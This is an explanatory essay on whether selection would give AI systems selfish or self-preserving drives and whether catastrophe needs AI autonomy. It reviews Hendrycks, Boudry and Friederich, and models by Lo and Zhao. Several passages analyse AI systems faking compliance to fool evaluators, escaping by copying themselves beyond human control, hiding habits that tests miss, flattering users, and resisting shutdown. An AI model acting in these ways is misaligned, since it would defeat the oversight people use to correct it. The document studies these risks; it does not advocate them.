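# Whether Selection Would Give AI Systems Their Own Goals, and Whether Catastrophe Requires Autonomy

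## The two questions and the ideas they need

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work which once needed a human mind, such as holding conversations, writing software, helping with scientific research and operating other programs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, covers many dangers from these systems, including cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of human control over the systems. Much of the debate about loss of control draws on a comparison with living things. Animals protect themselves, compete for food and reproduce because natural selection favoured ancestors that did so.

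That comparison raises two questions. The selection question is whether the same kind of process would produce self-copying, competition for resources and self-preservation in AI systems. The autonomy question is whether an AI system must act without human direction before it can contribute to a catastrophe. An answer to one does not settle the other, though a popular and reassuring argument depends on inferring one from the other.

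### The reassuring argument

Written out in steps, the argument goes as follows.

1. Living things have drives to survive, reproduce and dominate because natural selection gave them those drives.
2. AI systems did not come about through natural selection.
3. So AI systems have no such drives.
4. A system without drives of its own will not act for itself. It will do what people direct it to do, or nothing.
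5. So AI systems cannot cause a catastrophe.

The best-known version of steps 1 to 4 appears in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun. The writer S. Abbas Raza had already gone further in a short essay, *The Values Of Artificial Intelligence* (Edge, 2015). Raza described two ways to build an AI. Engineers could program it and choose what it wants. Or they could reproduce the workings of the human brain, but they would still end up choosing, because a brain's values suit a human body with human needs. Raza thought that only a long process of evolution could give a machine desires of its own, and that nobody was proposing to put AI through one.

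The selection question bears on steps 1 to 3. Step 2 may be false, or may stop being true as people change how they build and use AI systems. Even if step 2 is true, step 3 does not follow. Lightning causes house fires, but a house that lightning did not strike may still be on fire. The argument needs the stronger premise that selection is the *only* thing that can produce such drives. Raza asserted something close to this. Other writers deny it, arguing that systems with very different final goals would have reasons to use the same means, such as staying in operation. This thesis, called instrumental convergence, does not require evolution.

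The autonomy question bears on steps 4 and 5. Step 4 treats having no drives of one's own as the same as waiting for instructions. A system's own goal is an aim that it pursues across situations and that no developer or user gave it. A program with no such goals might still pursue a user's aim through many actions that nobody checks. Step 5 needs the further premise that only a system acting for itself could cause a catastrophe.

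That last premise has surprisingly little support. Raza granted that someone might build intelligent robots as weapons, but replied that these would threaten humanity no more than existing weapons do. Existing weapons include nuclear ones, so the comparison offers little reassurance. Zador and LeCun, who make the best-known case for the first four steps, reject step 5 and the conclusion. They expect people to turn AI into weapons, and they can imagine a third world war between robot armies that stay under human command throughout.

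### What selection requires

Whether step 2 is true depends on what counts as natural selection. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation). Individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in reproductive success). Parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that do so too (heredity). Lewontin wrote that the population will evolve while all three conditions hold. Selection is change in a population because some heritable variants survive or reproduce more than others. A variant's fitness is the expected number of copies it leaves in the next generation.

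Antibiotic resistance is a familiar example of selection. Suppose a patient carries a billion bacteria, and one in a million happens to have a mutation that protects it from a drug. A dose kills all but one in 10,000 of the unprotected bacteria and none of the protected ones. About 100,000 unprotected bacteria survive, along with 1,000 protected ones, so the protected share rises from one in a million to about one in a hundred. The survivors divide and pass on their genes. If both kinds regrow at the same rate, a second dose leaves a population in which about 99 of every 100 bacteria resist the drug.

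The arithmetic is general. Write w₁ for the fitness of one variant and w₂ for the fitness of its rival. Then

odds after *t* rounds = starting odds × (w₁ ÷ w₂)ᵗ

where the odds are the number of the first variant for each one of the second. In the example the ratio is 10,000, and two rounds turn odds of one to a million into odds of a hundred to one. Much smaller advantages also work quickly. In a plant that Lewontin discussed, pollen with one version of a gene had an advantage of 2.7 to 1 over pollen with the other, enough to make the losing version ten times rarer in 2.3 generations.

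Bacteria can become resistant to a drug without wanting anything, planning to defeat the drug or foreseeing the next dose. The results are still serious. One in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections worldwide resisted antibiotic treatment in 2023, according to World Health Organization (WHO) figures in PAHO's *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025). Resistant bacteria directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019, according to a WHO estimate reported by UN News (2025).

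The three conditions do not require genes or living things. Lewontin pointed out that they specify no mechanism of inheritance, so traits could pass from parent to offspring through teaching instead of DNA. The conditions also do not require a struggle over scarce resources. If one of two strains of bacteria divides faster than the other, they are under selection even when they have more broth than they can use.

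His most striking example involves no organisms. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put a single molecule of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, into a mixture of its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced mutant molecules, and some of these came to dominate the mixture. One mutant resisted a substance that slows copying. With that substance present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes, so in 41 minutes the original would multiply about a thousandfold and the mutant about 1.5 millionfold. Without the substance, both doubled every minute and the mutant had no advantage. A variant's fitness therefore depends on its environment, and a change of environment can create or remove its advantage.

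The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* reviews exceptions that philosophers have found to Lewontin's conditions. Some populations meet all three conditions but don't evolve, because selection keeps several variants in balance. The philosopher Samir Okasha has identified a subtler problem, which is that the individuals that leave many offspring may not be the ones whose offspring resemble them. This matters in practice for AI, because if a company sold millions of copies of one program and then built its successor from scratch, the first program's popularity would not shape the second.

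The conditions also don't specify who or what does the sorting. It can be a drug, a drought, or a farmer choosing which sheep to breed. Darwin explained natural selection by comparing it to the work of breeders.

### What an AI system is, and how one copies it

Most of today's leading AI models are neural networks, large webs of simple calculating units loosely inspired by brain cells. Each connection between two units has a numerical strength, called a weight. Training sets these weights. An algorithm runs examples through the network and, where the output is wrong, adjusts the weights to improve it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers first train a model on billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then refine the model, for instance by rewarding the outputs that people prefer.

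This matters for Raza's version of the argument, which assumes that engineers can write an AI's values into it. Developers of modern models choose the training examples and rewards instead of writing the behaviour line by line, and the dispositions that training produces may not be the ones they intended. Ordinary training adjusts one set of weights and does not copy some variants more than others, so it is not selection in Lewontin's sense. Selection can still occur when developers produce several versions of a model and build only on the ones that do well in tests.

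A model is one part of the product people use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that joins several models, such as GPT-5, to a chat window, web access and other software. Many systems contain a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's message ("answer politely", "never give out customer records"). An agent is an AI model that is connected to tools, such as a web browser or a store of notes, and works on a task over many steps. Deployment means putting a system to its intended use, whether inside the company that made it or among the public. Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, which is called an open-weight release.

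"Copying an AI system" can mean copying different parts of it. The weights are a computer file, so the copy can be exact, and making it costs very little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to develop a leading system from scratch. Running the copy still requires suitable computers. The system prompt is text, so someone can copy it and give it to a different model. Copying an agent's memory, the notes it has stored from earlier work, passes on what it has learned since deployment. A model can also inherit traits more loosely through distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, sometimes with as few as 1,000 examples. The student comes to resemble the teacher although nobody has copied the teacher's weights.

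Exact copies of an AI system don't vary, but further training, prompt edits or new memory entries can introduce differences that later copies can inherit. A firm might run a hundred customer-service agents on identical weights, each with a slightly different system prompt. Every week it keeps the ten prompts whose agents close the most complaints and writes the next hundred as small variations on those ten. The prompts vary, new prompts resemble old ones, and some leave more descendants than others. All of Lewontin's conditions hold, though the weights never change and no agent has any interest in the outcome. Prompts that close more complaints spread, and they may do so through good service or by making customers give up.

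Real developers do something similar. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, describes repeated rounds of variation and selection on system prompts, users' prompts and whole models. He is a leading sceptic about evolutionary arguments for AI risk, so both sides accept that selection can act on AI systems. Step 2, read strictly, is therefore too strong. The dispute is over what kind of selection this is and what traits it would favour.

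### Catastrophe and autonomy

In this report, a catastrophe means mass death or a lasting loss of human control over society. A wave of unemployment or a costly failure of the banking system would not count unless it led to one of those outcomes. The definition applies whether a machine, a person or a chain of accidents causes the outcome.

Resistant bacteria have no aims, yet they kill on a scale that would count as mass death, so a thing can be extremely dangerous without wanting anything. This example does not settle whether catastrophe requires autonomy, because bacteria spread and multiply without human direction, unlike an AI system that had no aims and did only what people told it to do.

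For now, autonomy can mean acting without human direction. The word has several senses, and a system may be autonomous in one but not another. For example, an agent might take hundreds of steps without asking for approval but be unable to copy itself.

### From Butler to the present dispute

Less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler compared machines to evolving species in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter of 13 June 1863 to the New Zealand newspaper The Press, signed "Cellarius". He proposed that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals. He thought that machines would one day hold supremacy over the earth and keep humans much as humans keep horses and dogs, and he wanted every machine destroyed at once. Yet Butler's machines have no ambition or greed, and they rely on people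 to build and repair them. They gain supremacy because more and more people spend their lives tending them, so the letter is an early argument that humans could lose control to machines without drives. The modern dispute took shape when Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, used Lewontin's conditions to argue that competition would favour selfish AI systems. Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, replied that people breed AI systems much as they breed domestic animals. In 2026, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned of "evolvable AI", meaning systems that replicate with heritable variation. Boudry objected in a commentary that they had overstated how near the danger is, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*,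 answered that the stakes are too high to wait for the danger to become obvious.

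## The argument that selection would make AI systems selfish

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wrote his paper for general readers. Its main argument has four steps.

1. AI systems differ from one another, new ones resemble old ones, and some spread more than others. So they meet Lewontin's conditions.
2. Competition between firms and between states weakens people's ability to steer AI development, so natural selection may come to dominate it.
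3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.
4. So the most influential AI systems will tend to be selfish.

Hendrycks's conclusion is only about the most influential AI systems. He accepts that some developers may build altruistic AI, but he expects others to build less altruistic systems that outcompete it. His conclusion could therefore hold even if one careful company built a safe model.

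He thinks AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions easily. Armies, companies and private users want different things, so there will be many systems. Developers copy, modify and imitate existing systems, and even those who train a model from scratch reuse earlier designs and data. Some systems will also spread more than others, though not always for good reasons. Suppose a company runs one AI system that staff can easily switch off and another that is built into payroll, scheduling and customer records. When the company cuts costs, it is more likely to keep the second system, even though that system has done nothing to prevent its removal.

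Hendrycks argues that competition pushes firms to relax their control over AI systems. A firm that hands work to an AI system checks the output carefully at first, but after months without a mistake it drops the checks to save money, and rivals that keep checking fall behind. Firms may also loosen their instructions. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it, and it will do better whenever an undetected crime is profitable. Hendrycks sees the same pressure in the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that engineers could inspect. Today's neural networks perform far better, but even their makers understand them poorly. That history does show developers giving up transparency for performance, but the argument needs the stronger claim that developers will also lose the power to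 decide which systems to copy.

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it increases a system's own propagation at others' expense, whether or not the system intends this. Male lions kill cubs that other males fathered, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, drives an infected ant to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. Neither animal needs to be malicious. Hendrycks also counts AI systems as selfish if they get users addicted, charm their owners into keeping them switched on, or automate a job and leave people out of work, even though such systems might have no idea what a human is.

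This definition answers the objection that machines have no desires, but it also makes the conclusion weaker than it sounds. By the same standard, tractors count as selfish towards farm labourers, because they spread by taking over the labourers' work. A world full of AI systems that are selfish in this sense might be bad, but it takes further argument to show that such systems would deceive people and seize power.

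Selfishness does not imply self-preservation, as Hendrycks himself points out in an appendix. A worker bee dies when it stings an intruder, but its death protects relatives that carry the same genes. Selection preserves the information that passes from copy to copy. An agent that shuts down when its user asks could spread well if users like that and order more agents like it.

### Where selection could act on AI systems

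In the first step, "AI systems" covers several different things. Selection could act on them in at least five places, and the case that it does is much stronger in some places than in others.

| Where | What varies | What the next round inherits | Who or what selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight updates in training | Usually nothing, since a single network changes step by step | The adjusted weights | Nobody chooses among rivals; the training score sets the direction |
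| Developers choosing models | Trial versions of a model | Weights, data and training methods | The developer, by test results, cost and expected sales |
| Customers choosing products | Competing products | Whatever firms keep or imitate from the winners | Buyers and users |
| Copying of prompts and memories | The wording of instructions and notes | The text, with any edits | Users, firms or an automatic scoring program |
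| Agents copying themselves | Weights, code and memories | Potentially everything, including changes | Access to computers, security measures and attempts to shut copies down |

**Training.** Ordinary training resembles selection mathematically, though it is a different process. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank showed in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) that one formula covers both. In each case, a trait changes in proportion to how steeply performance rises with it, and a second factor scales the change. In a population, that factor is the amount of variation, while in a single network the training algorithm supplies it. Training can therefore shape behaviour as thoroughly as selection does. But performance is measured differently in the two processes. For a hare it is surviving offspring, and for a network it is the score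 on a task that developers set. Being good at getting copied does not normally raise that score. Training may still produce dangerous dispositions, but Hendrycks's argument would not explain them.

When a developer builds on the best of several trial versions, the traits that spread depend on what the developer rewards. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, modelled copies of an agent that must choose between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. In each round the environment rewards the same action for every copy, and only the copies that took that action reproduce. If the environment rewards the task in 80 percent of rounds, a line of copies that always does the task dies out the first time the environment rewards obeying the rule. The line that grows fastest has 80 percent of its copies do the task and 20 percent obey the rule, even though each copy then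 succeeds only 68 percent of the time. If the environment always rewards the task, the line that always does the task wins. The all-or-nothing reproduction makes the result unusually stark, but the model is a clear counterexample to the idea that selection favours ruthlessness as such.

Developers have begun to automate some of this work. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents rewrite their own code, test the variants and build on the ones that do best. In a theoretical comparison, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) found that agents which generate and test their own variants adapt faster than a population that relies on selection alone, provided they learn well enough. But if the test measures the wrong thing, generating more variants only produces the wrong behaviour sooner, while the scores keep improving.

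Inheritance is the weakest part of the case for selection by customers, since a firm may build its next product from scratch. Hendrycks's example of web browsers shows that a winner's traits can still carry over. Users abandoned Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and Microsoft built its replacement, Edge, on the technology that underlies Google's Chrome. The strength of selection depends partly on speed. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) includes in the "intensity" of selection how quickly users adopt and drop agents and how quickly developers replace them. It also notes that a behaviour's success can depend on how common it is. For example, a negotiator that bluffs might do well among trusting negotiators but badly among other bluffers. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users who tend to copy whichever assistants and prompts perform better,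 but it does not measure how readily real customers imitate one another.

When selection acts on prompts and memories, a round might take minutes. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents with mutated system prompts developed undesirable traits that the market did not directly reward. Inheritance is less reliable than it looks, because a prompt that produces a behaviour in one model may not produce it in that model's successor.

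The argument would be strongest for agents that copied themselves. No person would approve each copy, so any trait that led to more copies would spread whether or not anyone wanted it. At the levels where developers, customers and firms choose, Lewontin's conditions can hold without implying that anything bad will spread. Even when the conditions hold, the direction of selection remains in question as well as its intensity, though Hendrycks writes that only the intensity does.

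### Whether helping humans would spread

Natural selection has also produced much cooperation. Vampire bats, for instance, regurgitate blood for members of their group that failed to feed that night. Hendrycks considers several mechanisms that could explain such behaviour and argues that none would protect humans from AI.

**Kin selection** favours help between relatives. The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the condition:

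relatedness × benefit to the recipient > cost to the helper

Under Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads when relatedness times the recipient's gain exceeds the helper's loss. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so if an animal loses one offspring by helping a sister have three more, the gain counts as 1.5 against a loss of 1, and the gene spreads. Hendrycks states this inequality backwards, but the correct version supports him. AI systems and humans inherit nothing from a common source that could include a tendency to help, so their relatedness is zero, and no benefit to one is large enough for kin selection to favour a sacrifice by the other. Two exact copies of an AI system have a relatedness of one, so kin selection could favour sacrifices for each other. Hendrycks adds that humans are more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and that we treat cows badly. That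 comparison is less convincing, because relatedness in Hamilton's rule measures how much more likely than average the recipient is to carry the same inherited tendency to help, not overall similarity.

Shared ancestry is also not the only thing that can make helping pay. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, modelled AI systems that either spend some of their resources on a service to humans or put everything into their own copying. Humans reward the helpful systems, but sometimes make mistakes. If accuracy is the chance that a helpful system gets the reward, and a selfish system gets it only when humans err, selection favours consistently helpful systems when

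(2 × accuracy − 1) × reward ≥ cost of helping

The term in brackets plays the same role as relatedness in Hamilton's rule. Suppose helping reduces a system's copying by 10 percent of its normal rate, and the reward raises it by 15 percent. At 90 percent accuracy, rewards raise a helpful system's copying by an average of 12 percentage points more than an unhelpful system's, which outweighs the loss from helping. At 70 percent accuracy the difference is 6 points, which is too small. At 50 percent, humans are rewarding at random, so helping never gives a system an advantage. AI systems that make humanity richer therefore gain no advantage from it if people spend the extra money on all AI systems alike.

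**Reciprocity** is help in return for help. The biologist Robert Trivers identified conditions for it. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) lists them as repeated encounters, recognition of individuals, and payoffs that make mutual cooperation better than mutual betrayal. Reciprocity can also work through reputation, when third parties reward those known to be helpful. Hendrycks thinks both kinds of reciprocity, as well as commerce, will protect humans only while humans have something to offer. He points out that people seldom cooperate with ravens, and that sufficiently advanced AI may have as little reason to cooperate with people.

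Someone who is better at everything can still gain from trading with a weaker party, because time spent on one task cannot be spent on another. But this does not guarantee that the weaker party earns enough to live on.

Lo and Zhao's model assumes that a faulty update can disable every copy of a system at once and that people prefer to restore systems that have helped them, so helping works like insurance. Suppose such a failure has a 2 percent chance of happening in each cycle of training and deployment, helping puts a system at a 10 percent disadvantage, and people offer no other reward. Even if people never misjudge a system, selection favours helping at most 20 percent of the time. Once a system's own capacity to recover reaches about a fifth of what humans can provide, selection stops favouring help. Humans could therefore lose this protection while AI systems still depended on them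 for most of their repairs.

Hendrycks is right that reciprocity can fail as AI systems become more independent, and it may fail earlier than he suggests. But in the same model, AI systems' ability to repair themselves is not enough to make it fail. If people also reward helpful systems in normal times, and the reward makes up for what the systems lose by helping, selection favours helping however well they can repair themselves. The outcome therefore depends on whether humans keep control of resources that AI systems need to spread, and whether they reward the helpful ones. Checking which systems are helpful takes effort, and people who leave it to others enjoy the same benefits. Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

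**Group selection** favours groups whose members cooperate. Hendrycks argues that mixed groups of humans and AI systems would lose to groups of AI systems alone, unless the humans added something. He also warns that group selection encourages hostility to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their own troop and attack outsiders viciously.

All of this follows if humans contribute nothing, but at present people own the chips, sign the contracts and keep the power stations running. A group made up only of AI systems would first have to replace them. Hendrycks is forecasting what AI will be able to do, and he cannot derive that forecast from evolutionary theory. He also thinks cooperation in groups could be useful to humans. One of his proposals is a coalition of AI systems, with human help, that would restrain selfish members, although he concedes that it might turn on people.

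**Moral reasoning** is the hope that more intelligent systems will also be more ethical. Hendrycks replies that this hope depends on three claims: reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and an AI system that knows them will act on them. He gives the example of a powerful AI that decides to maximise total pleasure and concludes that it should replace humans with digital minds that use less space and energy. If each claim had an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all three were true would be only about half. This is a good argument against complacency, but it does not show that AI systems will behave badly, because developers can train a system to treat people well without waiting for it to discover ethics. Whether that disposition would last under selection depends on which systems people copy.

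### Cowen's objection

The economist Tyler Cowen raised this point soon after the paper appeared. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, published on Marginal Revolution, he complained that Hendrycks had drawn extreme conclusions without a formal model, although biology and economics have many suitable ones. Cowen wanted any such model to include two assumptions.

One assumption is that people, at least for a while, will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them. They preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 because it was better. Cowen did not want ruthless employees himself, and doubted that everyone else did. The other assumption is that people can use what economists call principal-agent contracts, which reward someone for doing a job well on another's behalf. AI systems might still shirk a little, but if they shirked completely, people would stop investing in them.

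The complaint about the missing model is fair. Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation from evolutionary biology but never puts numbers into it. He does take some account of people's choices, since usefulness is the first item on his list of traits that could help an AI system spread. The second is merely *appearing* useful, and this is where he and Cowen really disagree. A flattering adviser may please its user while giving bad advice, and a trading agent that manipulates a market may please its owner at everyone else's expense. Contracts don't remove the problem, since they can reward only what the payer can observe. Still, Cowen has identified a gap. If people do much of the selecting, the argument has to show that their choices favour selfish systems, and Hendrycks mostly gives examples of how they might.

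### Copying against correction

The Price equation is a good place to start on the model Cowen asked for, because it separates the effect of copying from the effect of changing the copies. Let *z* be the amount of some trait that a system has, *w* the number of copies it leaves, and *w̄* the average of *w*. Let Δ*z* be the difference between the trait in a system and the average in its copies. Then

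change in the average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) ÷ *w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*) ÷ *w̄*

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more copies, and E is the average over the population. The covariance term is the effect of selection, and the other term is the effect of any change between a system and its copies, such as an edit by a developer.

As Frank stresses, the equation is just a way of writing down change, and it holds for any population. It cannot show that selfish traits will spread, only what we would need to measure to find out.

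In a hypothetical group of 100 customer-service agents, half have a habit of making subscriptions hard to cancel. The habit brings in money, so firms make 1.2 copies of each agent that has it and 1.0 copies of each agent that does not. The 50 agents with the habit become 60 and the others stay at 50, so the share with the habit rises from 50 percent to 60 ÷ 110, or about 54.5 percent. In the equation, *w* is the number of copies made of each agent, and *z* is 1 for agents with the habit and 0 for the rest. The average of *w* × *z* is 0.6, and the average of *w* times the average of *z* is 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55. The covariance is the difference, 0.05, and dividing it by the average of *w*, 1.1, gives the rise of about 4.5 percentage points.

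Now suppose developers remove the habit from one in ten of the copies that inherit it. Of the 60 copies, 54 keep it, so the share falls to 54 ÷ 110, or 49.1 percent. Correction removes 5.5 points, slightly more than selection added.

To find the break-even point, let *p* be the share of systems with the trait, 1 + *s* the number of copies each one leaves (against 1 for the others), and *r* the fraction of inheriting copies from which developers remove the trait. Before we divide by *w̄*, selection adds *sp*(1 − *p*) and correction subtracts *rp*(1 + *s*). Setting these equal and dividing by *p* gives

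*r* = *s*(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 + *s*)

With *s* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.5, the break-even rate is 0.1 ÷ 1.2, or 8.3 percent.

The rate depends on how common the trait is. As the trait becomes rarer, its carriers compete with more systems that lack it, so selection favors each carrier more strongly. If developers remove the habit from one copy in ten each round, its share falls from 50 percent and settles at 40 percent. To eliminate the habit, they must remove it from at least *s* ÷ (1 + *s*) of the copies in every round, which is one in six here. If a trait doubled the number of copies, they would have to remove it from half.

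These numbers are fairly encouraging, because correction can miss quite a lot and still outweigh a large advantage in copying. They also show a weakness in Hendrycks's claim that the conditions for natural selection are easy to meet. His appendix states the conditions more strictly, requiring that variants pass to the next generation "without developmental bias", and developers who correct copies introduce such a bias.

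In practice, correction could fail in several ways, one of which is that developers may not detect the bad habit they need to remove. Hendrycks cites Volkswagen, which installed software that made its cars run cleaner during emissions tests than on the road. Suppose that one system in a hundred has a form of the habit that no test detects, and that the other 99 do not have the habit. With the same advantage of 1.2 to 1, systems with the hidden habit make up more than half the population after 26 rounds. If a round is a cycle of training and deployment, which Lo and Zhao put at a few months to a year, that takes roughly six to 26 years. If a round is a weekly revision of prompts, it takes six months.

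Correction by only some developers may not be enough either. If the developers of half the copies remove the habit from one in ten of those that have it, and the rest do nothing, the overall removal rate is 5 percent, and the share of copies with the habit rises from 50 to 51.8 percent in the first round. Competition discourages correction further, because a firm that removes a profitable habit gives up the profit.

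Harsh penalties can backfire too. Lo and Zhao compared four kinds of AI system in a setting where people restrict the copying of any system they judge to be selfish, and judge wrongly 10 percent of the time. Selfish systems risk being restricted. Compliant systems help people and lose 10 percent of their copying by doing so. Systems that fake compliance lose 15 percent and always fool the evaluators. Systems that escape lose 20 percent by copying themselves through channels that people do not control. The table gives the number of copies each kind leaves, as a fraction of the number an unpenalised selfish system would leave.

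| Reduction in copying for systems judged selfish | Selfish | Compliant | Faking | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

Genuine compliance wins only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. A weaker penalty leaves selfishness advantageous, while a stronger one does too much harm to compliant systems that evaluators misjudge as selfish and doesn't affect those that fake compliance. The upper limit depends heavily on how good the evaluation is. If the error rate fell from 10 to 5 percent, or if faking carried a 20 percent disadvantage instead of 15, compliance would beat both faking and escape even under a total ban on copying systems judged selfish.

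## The reply that AI systems are bred by people

In those calculations, people have a good deal of power over which AI systems spread. Zador and LeCun did not need to appeal to that power, because they thought natural selection had nothing to do with AI.

In their Scientific American article, they argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and say that it does not supply the goal. Like horns or sharp claws, intelligence can help an animal dominate others but does not make the animal want to. Humans tend to link the two because intelligence helped our ancestors, who were often violent primates, gain status and have offspring. Among Asian elephants, females live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy while males fight for dominance, but nobody thinks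 the males are more intelligent.

The elephants are good evidence that intelligence can exist without much appetite for dominance, but not that it can exist without a survival instinct, which female elephants also have. For the latter claim, Zador and LeCun rely on the premise that AI did not go through natural selection. But developers keep some variants and discard others, so a better reply would accept that selection acts on AI and deny that it favours selfishness.

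Boudry and Friederich grant that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". He uses Lewontin's broad definition, which covers a farmer choosing sheep, to show that natural selection acts on AI. He then relies on what happens in the wild, where nobody does the choosing, to show that it produces selfishness. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions as fully as wolves do, yet people have bred many dogs for meekness and obedience, and have often killed the ones that attacked humans. Hendrycks noticed the distinction between breeding and selection in the wild, but set it aside because it makes little theoretical difference in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but argue that it greatly affects which traits spread.

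This objection shows that selfishness does not follow from Lewontin's conditions, but not that AI systems will be docile. Whether they are docile depends on who breeds them and what those breeders want.

### How Darwinian is AI development?

To make the contrast more precise, Boudry and Friederich borrow the idea of a "Darwinian space" from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. The space has several scales, each measuring one way in which a population can resemble the textbook cases of natural selection. Some populations are close to the textbook end of every scale, while others meet Lewontin's conditions but are marginal cases.

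One scale is how accurately copies are made. Selection requires some differences between copies, but if copies differ too much from the original, a useful trait disappears before it can spread. Cells initially miscopy about one DNA letter in 100,000, and proofreading and repair reduce the rate to one in ten billion or less. Computers copy files so accurately that accidental errors hardly matter, so AI systems vary mainly because someone retrains or edits them. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks never makes clear where the variation will come from.

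Another scale is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, an imaginary map on which each point is a possible design and the height of the ground is its fitness. On smooth ground, small changes in design make small changes in fitness, so a population can climb in small steps. On rugged ground, it may get stuck on a low hill because every route to a higher one first goes down. AI probably has both kinds of ground, since rewording a prompt often makes little difference, while deleting one line of code can stop an agent from working at all. But engineers, unlike bacteria, can also abandon a design and build a new one from scratch, which takes them to another hill without going down first.

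In textbook inheritance, which is vertical, traits pass from parent to offspring. In horizontal inheritance, they pass between members of the same generation, as when one AI firm copies another's idea. Open-weight releases make this easier. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection "loses traction" as lines of descent become tangled, but this is the weakest part of their case. They acknowledge that bacteria also swap genes between lineages, yet this swapping is one way antibiotic resistance spreads. Tangled descent makes it harder to tell which lineage is most successful, but it can help a useful trait spread faster.

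Godfrey-Smith also considers how much an individual's success depends on its own features rather than on luck. An AI model, for example, might spread only because its maker already had millions of customers. Another of his scales is reproductive specialisation. In most animals, only eggs and sperm contribute to the next generation, so offspring do not inherit a parent's scars. Many AI products have a similar barrier, because the developer builds the next version from its own files, unaffected by what happened to any one customer's copy. Agents that pass their memories to new agents lack this barrier.

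Boudry and Friederich care most about how blind or directed change is. Engineers direct variation when they make changes they expect to help, as aircraft designers do when they use physics instead of trying wings at random. Breeders direct selection when they decide which variants to keep. AI developers direct both, but Boudry and Friederich consider directing selection more important, since breeding only from gentle dogs will lead to gentle dogs even if the variation is random.

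AI development is therefore a marginal case of natural selection. But these scales measure resemblance to evolution in the wild, and a process that differs from it can still be dangerous. Directed variation, for example, could produce a harmful ability much sooner than random mutation would.

### Domesticated and feral

Biologists usually call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction. Domestication comes in degrees. Most house cats choose their own mates, so by this standard they are only partly domesticated. Animals that escape and breed without human control become feral.

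Boudry and Friederich classify today's AI systems as domesticated because people decide what to build, test and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models in the wild. They stress that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". An army could breed AI systems to kill, just as people have bred some dogs to fight.

Competition might still lead developers to breed something that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich respond with the history of two other risky technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines that seem dangerous. For example, the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures and contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become one of the safest sources of energy, although critics predicted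 that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards.

These cases show that competition need not make a technology more dangerous. How far they apply to AI depends on why they turned out well. Airline customers are the people most likely to die in a crash, so they have a strong reason to demand safety, while a criminal who uses an AI system to defraud pensioners has no such reason. Nuclear power is a closer match, since an accident can harm people who never bought the electricity, but regulators deserve much of the credit for its safety. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI will be harder to regulate. Reactors can fail in a limited number of well-understood ways, such as a loss of coolant. General-purpose AI could cause harm in many unrelated ways, and its makers do not fully understand how it works.

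They also consider whether an AI system could subvert its own breeding by hiding traits that people would reject. They answer that a system would do this deliberately only if it already cared about its own survival, so the deception cannot explain where that concern came from. This is a fair reply to stories in which a scheming AI system fools its makers, but it does not address harmful habits that tests miss, which can spread without any system trying to hide them.

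Boudry and Friederich's reassurance is also conditional. They would expect AI systems to seek dominance and resist being switched off if the systems copied themselves with variation and without supervision, and competed for computing time and money over many generations. They cannot rule out that someone will bring this about, by accident or on purpose. They add that intelligent systems that escaped human control might plan their own successors, in which case the systems' evolution would not be blind. Boudry and Friederich's theoretical point would still hold, but people would have lost control.

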